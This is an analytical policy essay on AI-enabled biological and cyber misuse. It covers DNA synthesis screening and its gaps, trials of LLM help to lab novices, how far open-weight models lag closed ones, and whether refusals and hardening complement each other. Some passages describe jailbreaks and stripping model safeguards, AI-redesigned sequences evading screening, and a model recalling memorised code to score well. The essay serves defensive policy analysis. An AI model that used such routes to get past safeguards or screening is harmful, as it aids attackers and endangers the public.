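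American and European laws alone would not be enough to reach the 80% target. About 25% of gene-length suppliers are in the United States, 11% in the EU and 33% in China. Even if all of these suppliers screened, coverage would be only 69%, so the target also depends on voluntary screening or new laws elsewhere. Leading Chinese suppliers have taken steps of their own, but a plan that leaves out China could cover at most about 67% of suppliers.

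### When AI redesigns the sequence

Screening software looks for similarity to known threats, so a sequence that looks different but works the same way could escape it. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues tested this in a study that *Science* published in October 2025. They used freely available protein-design software to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, and ran them through four screening tools, which missed many of them. The researchers then worked with the tools' makers to fix this, and the tools then caught on average about 97% of the versions most likely to still work.

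The researchers did this entirely on computers and made none of the dangerous proteins. According to IFP's guide, scientists later redesigned a few harmless proteins in a similar way and made them, but these did not reliably keep their function. So the danger was probably smaller than the number of missed sequences suggests.

Screening is the one biological defence that can be updated like software. Its makers can fix a flaw and send out an update that protects every supplier that installs it. They also have to keep fixing it as attackers' tools improve. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* from SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, describes a version of the model without safeguards that found a way past certain screening systems, though the method would be inconvenient to use in practice. A better algorithm does not help with suppliers that do no screening.

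### Machines, services and live pathogens

An attacker might avoid suppliers by using a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. The new US policy requires these machines to block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, but it applies only to new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that laboratories already own many older ones, which manufacturers may offer to buy back but do not have to.

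Few laboratories have such machines so far, and they cannot yet make very long sequences, so there is still time to build in controls. But in November, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that, as far as they knew, nobody was working on the problem full-time.

Short pieces of DNA are another gap in screening. Up to five times as many companies make them as make whole genes, and a short piece gives screening software less information. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worries that a buyer could divide an order among suppliers so that none of them sees the whole order. Some software can already screen pieces shorter than the policy's limit of 50 nucleotides, but catching a divided order also requires competing companies to share information about their customers. The companies have begun work on a clearinghouse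 for this. Monrad and colleagues now think that screening whole genes is not enough by itself, because scientists have become better at joining short pieces.

Someone who obtains a live pathogen needs much less synthetic DNA, or none. Contract laboratories, which run experiments for customers, could also do some of an attacker's work without knowing its purpose. Sentinel Bio started a programme on both risks in November, so broad controls are probably years away. Existing checks also have gaps. *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026) reports that US border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it.

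Laboratories run by AI agents could make these services more important. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a system in Shanghai that turns plain-language requests into DNA experiments. People still had to build it, prepare its chemicals and deal with some breakdowns, and its demonstrations involved no living cells. AutoDNA does not show that a novice could do dangerous work, but it does suggest that customers may eventually need less laboratory skill. That would make it more important for laboratory owners to know who their customers are.

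### How much AI helps in the laboratory

Laboratory work is itself a barrier because much of it depends on "tacit knowledge", skills that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. AI models do very well on written tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting in their own specialities, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). Such tests don't measure whether a model helps a beginner do laboratory work.

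*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience were given 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Their tasks stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants were given only a goal for each task and had to work out the method and materials themselves.

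Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

Other results slightly favoured AI. Of the participants with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, but they had not originally planned this analysis, and its uncertainty range includes no effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

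For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read the AI group's conversations and notebooks to find out where people went wrong. In one of the core tasks, the original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong one. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, so the 12 who succeeded were 41% of those who could have.

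The models often gave bad advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Better advice would probably have helped, though by less than the 41% implies. The people who chose correctly despite poor advice may have been more careful or able than the rest, in which case they would also have done better at the lab work.

Scientists at SecureBio go further and call relying on lab inexperience a weak security strategy. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. Diagnosing a new kind of failure takes years of experience, but they argue that the simplest routes to harm do not require it. The trial supports them on the basic skills, since more than half of even the control group learned to grow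 cells. It gives less support to the rest of their argument. After eight weeks, only nine of the 153 participants had completed the whole core sequence, even though they all had a proper laboratory and no need for secrecy.

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* raises a different objection, that novices are the wrong people to study because help for experts matters more and will come first. This is plausible, since people who already have the practical skills can use good advice immediately. It also makes the trial less reassuring, because nobody in it had those skills.

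### Physical controls and open models

The main argument for physical controls is that a DNA supplier can refuse an order whichever AI model the customer used to write it. This argument is correct but limited. An attacker who removes the refusals from an open-weight model gets past the developer's safeguards but still needs to obtain the DNA.

Open models can still weaken physical controls by making attackers more capable. A model can help someone redesign a sequence, find a careless supplier or get by with less experience. Physical controls therefore do not depend on model refusals, but their effectiveness depends partly on what models can do. The screening repair addressed design software that anyone could download, so chatbot refusals would not have prevented the problem.

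There is less public evidence about open-weight models' abilities in biology than in hacking. In April 2026, SecureBio compared GPT-5.5 with leading closed and open-weight models and found that it scored at or near the top on tests of expert knowledge, above every human expert. The comparison doesn't establish how much less help an attacker would get from the best open-weight model. Hong and colleagues' trial is a rough guide to that help, because it used closed models from mid-2025 without classifiers, which resemble an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. But the best open-weight models have presumably overtaken those closed models, so the trial probably understates the help they can give now.

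Physical controls have gaps and take too long to build, as critics usually point out. An attacker can look for an unscreened supplier, an old machine or a live sample, and governments took 16 years to move from voluntary guidance to a rule that covers part of one country's market. But gaps matter less if attackers cannot be sure where they are and if suppliers report failed attempts to the police. Monrad and colleagues want better ways to pass on such warnings, which they see as an increasingly important complement to refusals and access controls.

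### Detecting an outbreak

If all these controls fail, the next defence is to notice the outbreak early. Doctors may report unusual illnesses, and many countries test wastewater, a practice that spread during the COVID-19 pandemic. Most routine tests detect only specific known pathogens, so they could miss a new one. Metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, could find it, but costs more and is much less common. Sewage works and sequencing laboratories already exist, so a well-funded government could probably build a useful national network in a year or two, though worldwide coverage would take much longer.

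Even a short delay in detection can let an outbreak grow much larger. If infections double every five days, doctors who discover an outbreak two weeks earlier will find it at about a seventh of the size. Early warning only helps, however, if someone believes it and people have a way to protect themselves.

### Masks, clean air and vaccines

Respirators, close-fitting masks that filter the air, work against airborne pathogens that nobody has identified yet. Governments ran short of them in 2020. Governments can build stockpiles within months or a few years, depending on how much factories can produce. The first priority would be hospital staff and the people who keep power, water and food supplies running. The stockpiles need replacing as they age, which is an easy expense to cut in years without a pandemic.

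Like masks, better ventilation, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps work against many pathogens, but people do not have to remember to wear anything. A school can put a portable filter in a classroom within weeks. Refitting a country's buildings would probably take decades, since most owners replace ventilation systems only during major renovations.

Vaccines take longer because someone has to identify the pathogen first. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the first people outside trials received a fully tested vaccine in December. This was extraordinarily fast and built on years of research into related viruses. Even so, low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage, according to IFP's guide.

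In 2021 the G7 governments backed a target of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. If infections double every five days, they double 20 times in 100 days, which is roughly a millionfold increase. Real outbreaks slow down as people change their behaviour or become immune, but vaccines would still arrive too late to be the first response. Masks, clean air and distancing have to slow the spread until vaccines are ready.

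AI could shorten parts of this process. Lloyd (2026), in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI*, argues that using AI for defence deserves at least as much attention as the threat. But designing a vaccine was already one of the quicker steps, and AI does much less to speed up safety trials, factory construction or delivery to remote clinics. Toner suggests doing more of the slow work before anyone has identified the pathogen, by developing universal flu vaccines and antivirals that work on many viruses, and by building factories that can quickly expand production. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

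### Compared with software

By the rough estimate given earlier, a typical open-source flaw takes a little over four months to go from report to installed patch. Only a few biological defences can be put in place that quickly, such as updating screening software, buying respirators already in stock, or setting up portable air filters. American screening rules will not cover every buyer until at least 2028, and new vaccines and better buildings take longer still.

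Governments have also used the available time badly. By Toner's account, the buffer period for biological misuse had begun by 2025. In May of that year, the US government ordered a replacement for its screening rules. It took 18 months to publish one, which will not fully apply for another 11 months.

Some biological defences keep working for years against many threats, whereas software defenders have to repeat their work for every flaw. A respirator that filters one airborne virus will filter the next one too. Starting early is therefore more valuable in biology than in software, because a government can stock respirators and improve ventilation without knowing which pathogen or AI model an attacker will use.

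## How long open-weight models lag behind closed ones

Restrictions on closed models can give society time to build these defences only while the closed models with a dangerous capability have working safeguards and no open-weight model has the same capability. If a developer releases a closed model without safeguards, attackers get its capabilities that day, even if open-weight models are years behind. Good safeguards on a closed model also protect very little if an equally capable open-weight model comes out on the same day.

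Let *L* be the open-weight lag on the capability an attacker needs. Let *B* be the time until he can get that capability from some closed model, whether by a jailbreak, by theft or by switching to a competitor with weaker safeguards. The restrictions then delay him by

min(*L*, *B*).

Suppose open-weight models are five months behind closed ones. Safeguards on a closed model that would hold for a year then delay misuse no longer than safeguards that would hold for five months. If a closed competitor that is easy to jailbreak catches up after two months, the delay is two months.

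This formula uses the same *B* and *L* for every attacker, but in practice *B* is short for a few experts and long for most people. *L* varies less, though an attacker who cannot afford to rent or buy large computers has to wait for a smaller model. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that wait at a year or less for models that run on a consumer graphics card.

### Counting the months

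To measure the lag, researchers give open-weight and closed models the same tasks. They find the earliest closed model that did as well as the open-weight one and count the months between the two releases. For example, GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, did about as well on cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, a lag of a little over four months.

The measured lag can depend on very small differences in score, because closed models improve in steps. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so the usual rule puts Kimi at least five months behind. But Kimi only narrowly beat GPT-5, which scored 150.0, and people who wanted an open-weight model as good as GPT-5 had waited about eight months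 for it.

The longer figure seems more relevant to misuse, which depends on when a fixed capability becomes available. Most published estimates use the usual rule, so they may understate how long attackers wait.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, a closed model released three days later. Some of the error probably shifts every model's score together, and that part would not affect the lag. Still, a lag calculated from one pair of models is only a rough estimate.

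### The published estimates

The main estimates come from Epoch, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), and CAISI (2026). CAISI names the closest closed model but does not give the lag in months, so its rows in the table show the gap between the two models' release dates.

| Source | Open-weight models | Capability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
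| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average of leading models | General | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average since January 2026 | General | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| AISI, internal tests | Models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 |

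AISI's study has two parts. In the first, models attempted 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight would normally need an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

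In the second part, AISI tested whether models could carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. "The Last Ones", the network AISI describes in most detail, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which puts it just under seven months behind.

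V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when it was new. V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore more than seven months, so the headline range of four to seven months describes GLM-5.2. Basing the range on GLM-5.2 is reasonable because an attacker can pick the best open-weight model available. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer networks to test on. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or loses track of a long job.

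The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one attempt on a network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker who waits for the open-weight version can therefore afford more attempts. Safeguards hardly hindered the testers. V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but it complied when they asked again.

AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Kimi K3, shortly before Moonshot AI was due to publish the model's weights in late July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) doesn't give the lag in months, but the results show a large gap. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times.

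The gap was wider on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the best closed models, tested with their safeguards switched off, achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

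### Why the estimates disagree

CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. Epoch's figures show the opposite, with a lag of four months in general ability and six or seven in hacking. The trends also differ. The lag AISI measured in hacking shrank after 2025, while the lag Epoch measured in general ability grew slightly. The evidence doesn't support a confident claim that open-weight models are catching up.

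Timing explains some of the disagreement between the estimates. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. When closed models jump, the measured lag grows by a month every month until an open-weight model makes the same jump. AISI and CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with models from before the April jump, and AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open-weight models would make that jump. Epoch's cyber estimate came out six months after the jump and placed GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached in about February.

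The measured lag also depends on the choice of tasks. The security company Irregular tests models on 13 attack scenarios in which each stage depends on the one before. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 completed none of them, although its overall hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three. Irregular saw closed models begin the same progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, which suggests a lag of about eight months on long attacks.

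Irregular also found that some scores may partly reflect memorisation. When it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, the model often recalled the original code from its training, which contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the correct version can spot a change without understanding the flaw. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so it is unclear whether memorisation makes the lag look shorter or longer than it is.

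AISI did little to adjust the prompts, tools and settings to get the best work out of the open-weight models, a process called elicitation. This makes the lag look longer than it is. Attackers can take as long as they like to make these adjustments, and can also train the models further.

Developers use new closed models internally before announcing them, so open-weight models lag further behind than researchers measure when they count from the announcement. The extra time helps society only if defenders can use the closed model before the announcement.

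Almost all of this evidence concerns hacking. AISI says explicitly that its results do not support conclusions about other capabilities, and none of these estimates measures the lag in biology. The general indices suggest a lag of three to six months, but a model can score well on mathematics and programming and still contain little information about viruses, especially if its developer has filtered that information out of the training data.

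### Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, explain that when the company restricted access, it worried less about the model's skill at finding flaws than about its ability to turn them into the building blocks of an exploit and combine those into a complete attack.

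Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August. If GLM-5.3 is as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits, the lag on that capability was a little under five months.

On 29 September Anthropic published its own comparison of GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, conclude that both models are strong at building complete exploits without human help. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports Anthropic's figures. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a second test, with 100 tasks based on open-source projects, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both scored zero on it.

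GLM-5.3's success rate on ExploitBench was 12%, while Z.ai reported 54.4% on the same benchmark, probably because Z.ai's score includes credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 scored 32% in the joint British and American test without ever achieving code execution.

The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough to be due to chance, particularly on the second test, but the tests could also have missed a real difference of a few percentage points. A less formal trial gives a better idea of what GLM-5.3 can do. An Anthropic researcher had it work for a day on a copy of a popular browser, and spent less than an hour of their own time on the task. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

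Fasano and colleagues also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. Simple techniques bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards running. According to Vonk, removing GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether costs about $1,200.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, because it sells closed models in competition with Z.ai, and the comparison makes open release look dangerous and Anthropic's safeguards look good. Anthropic also chose which attacks to try on Claude. Its claim about GLM-5.3's abilities is easier to trust than its claim about safeguards, because a company gains little by telling customers that a free model nearly equals one it had considered too dangerous to sell. Other tests also support the claim that GLM-5.3 was a big step. CAISI ranked it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work in its 17 September assessment,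 which Fasano and colleagues quote. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Epoch's estimate of six to seven months is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's results, because it places GLM-5.3 at a level from before Mythos Preview existed. Both could be right, since Epoch's index averages over many cyber skills and GLM-5.3 may be more advanced at building browser exploits than at the others. In that case, five months is the more relevant figure for someone who wants to attack browsers.

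By August, Mythos Preview was no longer the best closed model. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own comparison with the newer Mythos 5 on ExploitGym, another test of how well models build attacks. In six hours, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. The gap has probably widened since, because closed developers released stronger models in November, including GPT-6.2 Astra, but a wider gap makes no difference to an attacker for whom GLM-5.3 is already good enough.

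The delay also depended on other companies' safeguards. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that critics considered it equal to Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If they are right, Anthropic's decision to withhold its model kept the capability from ordinary customers for only 16 days. After that, attackers had to wait for GLM-5.3 only if they could not get past OpenAI's safeguards. In May, AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking help from OpenAI's newest chatbot, so the full five-month delay applied only to less skilled attackers.

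Five months is also only slightly longer than the rough four-month estimate for patching an open-source flaw. If a Glasswing member reported a flaw in April, a typical organisation could just about have installed the patch by the end of August, but a flaw reported in June would still have been unpatched on many machines when GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download.

GLM-5.3 also arrived sooner than the six to twelve months Anthropic forecast in June, though that forecast was about many companies and Z.ai is only one.

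### What makes the lag longer or shorter

Training a model to a given level gets cheaper over time, as GPT-3's falling cost showed. In a more recent example from the Epoch data, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, an estimate that Epoch labels speculative. Less than six months later, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴, roughly a tenth as many. A developer that follows the frontier can therefore work with a smaller budget, and it already knows that the goal is achievable.

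SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* cites Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the stage after pretraining. Axios adds that Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai announced the two models only two months apart. If post-training alone can add this much, a ban on training very large models would not stop a developer from making an existing one far more dangerous.

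A developer can also copy from a closed model through distillation. It sends the model many requests, collects the answers, and trains its own model to imitate them. This can be much cheaper than having a model discover the same skills by trial and error. Developers of closed models can make distillation harder by banning suspicious accounts and hiding their models' reasoning. Refusals should also help, because nobody can collect exploits that the closed model refuses to write.

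Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a model's skill came from distillation. Z.ai seems unlikely to have distilled Mythos Preview directly into GLM-5.3, because only Glasswing members could use it. But Z.ai could have distilled general programming skill from commercially available models and developed the rest through practice. Vetted access therefore probably slows competitors somewhat, but evidently not by much more than five months.

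Scarce chips lengthen the lag. In June, Pukar Hamal, the head of SecurityPal AI, said that China lacked the advanced chips and data to build a competitive frontier model, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). GLM-5.3 appeared less than two months later. It trailed Mythos 5 at building attacks, which is consistent with Hamal's claim. But it also shows the limits of relying on chip shortages to prevent misuse, because a shortage that keeps Chinese developers from leading may still let them match last spring's leading models by the end of the summer.

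If someone stole a closed model's weights and published them, the lag could end immediately. The usual measurements don't account for this risk, because they count only the models that developers choose to release.

The lag depends heavily on whether companies choose to publish their models' weights. In the Epoch data, the leading open-weight models come mostly from a few Chinese companies. One of them, Alibaba, has published the weights of some Qwen models but offers others, such as Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, only through an interface. If Z.ai and Moonshot AI also withheld the weights of their next models, the lag would lengthen even though nobody's ability to train models had changed. However, all of the leading companies would have to withhold their weights, because attackers need only one of them to publish.

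## Whether refusals and hardening raise each other's value

People who want to combine restrictions on AI models with hardening often call the two complementary. Bernardi and colleagues do, and compare them to mitigation (cutting emissions) and adaptation (adjusting to the warming that happens anyway) in climate policy. Climate economists have argued about the word "complementary" for years.

*Can adaptation and mitigation be complements?* (Ingham, Ma and Ulph, 2013) distinguishes a loose and a technical meaning of "complementary". In the loose sense, two policies are complementary if a sensible government would use both, and would do more of both on learning that the danger was greater. Climate mitigation and adaptation are complementary in this sense. In the technical sense, two policies are complements only if a fall in the cost of one is a reason to do more of both. The paper finds that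 mitigation and adaptation usually don't meet this definition and are therefore substitutes. *The complementarity and comparability of climate change adaptation and mitigation* (Watkiss, Benzie and Klein, 2015), a review, found the same split between the economic literature, much of which calls the two substitutes, and the scientific literature, which calls them complementary because they address different risks.

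If refusals and hardening are substitutes in the technical sense, better refusals are a reason to spend somewhat less on hardening. If they are complements, neglecting one wastes part of the money spent on the other. Two small calculations show when each is true. Their inputs are invented, so they illustrate the logic and are not predictions.

### Many attempts or few

Suppose attackers make *m* attempts a year on average, at random times and independently of one another, and every attempt would succeed if nobody defended against it. Refusals stop a share *r* of the attempts, and hardening stops a share *h* of the rest. The expected number of successes is

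λ = *m*(1 − *r*)(1 − *h*),

and the chance of a year with no success at all is

*S* = exp(−λ).

The benefit of slightly better refusals is the derivative of *S* with respect to *r*, which is *m*(1 − *h*) exp(−λ). Differentiating again, this time with respect to *h*, gives the change in that benefit as hardening improves:

∂²*S*/∂*r*∂*h* = *m*(λ − 1) exp(−λ).

Every factor here is positive except possibly λ − 1, so refusals and hardening are complements when the expected number of successes, λ, is above one and substitutes when it is below one. The table shows the effect of raising *h* from 0.5 to 0.9.

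| Attempts a year | Share that refusals stop | Chance of no success, *h* = 0.5 | Chance of no success, *h* = 0.9 | Gain from hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.45 |

If there are 100 attempts in a year and no refusals, hardening that stops 90% of them still lets about ten through, so a year with no successful attempt is almost impossible. Refusals reduce the number of attempts enough for hardening to make a difference to that chance. If there are only two attempts to begin with, good refusals remove most of the danger, so hardening adds little.

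When λ is one, *S* is 37%, so the layers raise each other's value only in years when an attack is more likely than not to succeed.

The answer also depends on what one measures. *S* is the right measure for a danger like an engineered pandemic, where the first success is a catastrophe. With fraud or ransomware, each success adds to the damage, so the right measure is λ itself. Refusals prevent *mr*(1 − *h*) successes, which falls as *h* rises, so by this measure the layers are always substitutes. This counts against the common view, because fraud and ransomware attract the most attempts, and there the number of successes matters more than the first one. Pandemics probably attract few attempts, which also makes the layers substitutes. The best case for true complements is something like an attack on a power grid, where many people may try and one success could do great damage.

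Two defences can both be worth having even if they are substitutes. In the third row of the table, better hardening cuts the chance of a success from about 10% to 2%. If a success would mean a pandemic, that reduction is worth a great deal of money.

In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) uses nearly the same formula to ask how defenders would cope if AI multiplied the number of attacks. If each of *n* defences fails with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* independent attacks beats them all is 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ. In one of his examples, there are ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, and the chance that any of five attacks succeeds is one in a thousand. By the same formula, about 17 more such defences would keep the risk at that level against a million times as many attacks, because each one cuts the expected number of successful attacks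 by 57%.

Lohn points out that today's mass attacks are hardly independent. A worm repeats the same method, so a target's defences usually stop every attempt or none. A thousand copies of one attack therefore count as roughly one attempt in the calculation above. If AI lets criminals vary their attacks easily, each variant will count as a separate attempt, *m* will rise sharply, and the layers could change from substitutes to complements.

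### Attackers who beat both layers

In the example so far, an attacker who gets past refusals is no more likely than anyone else to get past hardening. But real attackers differ in skill. Suppose that 10 of the 100 attempts come from experts, who get past each layer half the time, and 90 come from novices, who get past each layer one time in 18. Each layer on its own still stops 90% of attempts, but experts now succeed 2.5 times a year on average and novices about 0.3 times. The average total rises from one success a year to about 2.8, and the chance of a year without any falls from 37% to 6%.

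Hardening also stops a smaller share of the attempts it faces when used with refusals than it would alone. Experts make half of the attempts that get past the refusals, so hardening stops only 72% of those attempts.

An earlier paper, *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019), accounts for this with a "dependence factor", which multiplies the chance that two defences fail together. In the paper's example, the factor is 2.8. It applies again with every added layer, so it hurts most when a defender relies on many weak defences. Knight and Leveson's separately written programs also tended to fail together. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini write in *Modelling software design diversity* that running several versions of a program clearly adds some reliability, but that it is hard to tell how much.

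One response is to prefer layers that fail for different reasons. Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour a less reliable safety technique over a more reliable one if its failures have less in common with those of the techniques already in use. Some hardening does well by this standard, such as respirators, which filter an expert's airborne virus as well as a novice's. AI-based code review may do worse. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that when closely related AI models write, defend and test the same software, the flaws that one introduces can be the ones the others tend to miss. It also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. If one company's AI model both refuses to write exploits and checks a bank's code, it could miss an unfamiliar type of flaw in both roles.

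Experts can also give novices part of their advantage by publishing open-weight models without safeguards. The novices in the example would then get past refusals every time, but would still struggle to break into a well-defended network.

Attackers who learn are harder to stop. Lohn (2026) considers an attacker who, after beating a defence once, can beat it every time. Two defences that each fail one time in 50 would stop all but one in 2,500 independent attempts, but an attacker who learns gets through both after about 98 failures. Detection can still stop such attackers. In another of Lohn's examples, 100,000 attackers each face 15 defences, and each defence takes about 20 attempts to break. If each attempt carries a 5% risk of discovery, the chance that any attacker gets through all 15 undetected is below 5%. Doubling the risk of discovery to 10% cuts that chance to roughly one in 100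 million.

This is a good argument for monitoring closed models, because monitoring can reveal an attacker while he is still practising. An attacker who practises on his own copy of an open-weight model runs no risk of being noticed until he touches a real target.

Security researchers have also studied how to divide money between layers of defence. *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection* (Haphuriwat and Bier, 2011) models the choice between securing individual targets and buying protection that covers many at once. An AI model's refusals are overarching protection, because they protect every hospital from that model's users, whereas a patch protects only the machines that install it. *Optimizing defensive resource allocation in layered systems* (2026), which deals with school shootings, finds that a defender can lower the risk by strengthening the outer layers, because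 they also protect the inner ones. But while a gunman has to get past the school gate to reach a classroom, a hacker can avoid a closed model's refusals once an equally good model is available to download, so the value of refusals as an outer layer depends on how long that takes.

### Adding time

Suppose a closed model with a dangerous capability appears in month 0 and an equally capable open-weight model appears in month *L*. Without defences, attackers would do one unit of harm a month. Hardening gradually makes their attacks impossible, and a share exp(−*t*/*T*) is still feasible after *t* months. A larger *T* means slower hardening, with 37% of attacks still feasible after *T* months. Refusals stop a share *r* of the attacks by people who use closed models. All attackers use closed models until month *L*. After that, only a share *s* still do, out of habit or because they cannot run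 an open-weight one.

With hardening alone, the total harm is the area under the curve, which is *T*. Refusals avert *rT*[1 − exp(−*L*/*T*)] of it before month *L* and *rsT* exp(−*L*/*T*) after it. Together, they avert

*V* = *rT*[1 − (1 − *s*) exp(−*L*/*T*)].

Suppose *r* is 0.9, *s* is 0.2 and *L* is five months, roughly the gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Refusals then avert 5.1 of 12 units if hardening is slow (*T* = 12 months) and 2.3 of 3 units if it is fast (*T* = 3 months).

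Each layer reduces the amount of harm the other averts. Refusals avert less than half as much harm when hardening is fast as when it is slow, because there is less left to avert. Speeding up hardening from 12 months to three averts 9 units of harm without refusals but only 6.2 with them. The layers look like complements if the effect of refusals is measured as a share of the harm, because that share rises from 43% to 76% when hardening is fast.

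This result does not depend on the chosen numbers. The derivative of *V* with respect to *T* is

*r*[1 − (1 − *s*)(1 + *L*/*T*) exp(−*L*/*T*)],

which is never negative, because 1 + *x* is never larger than exp(*x*). Slower hardening always makes refusals more valuable, so in this calculation the layers are substitutes.

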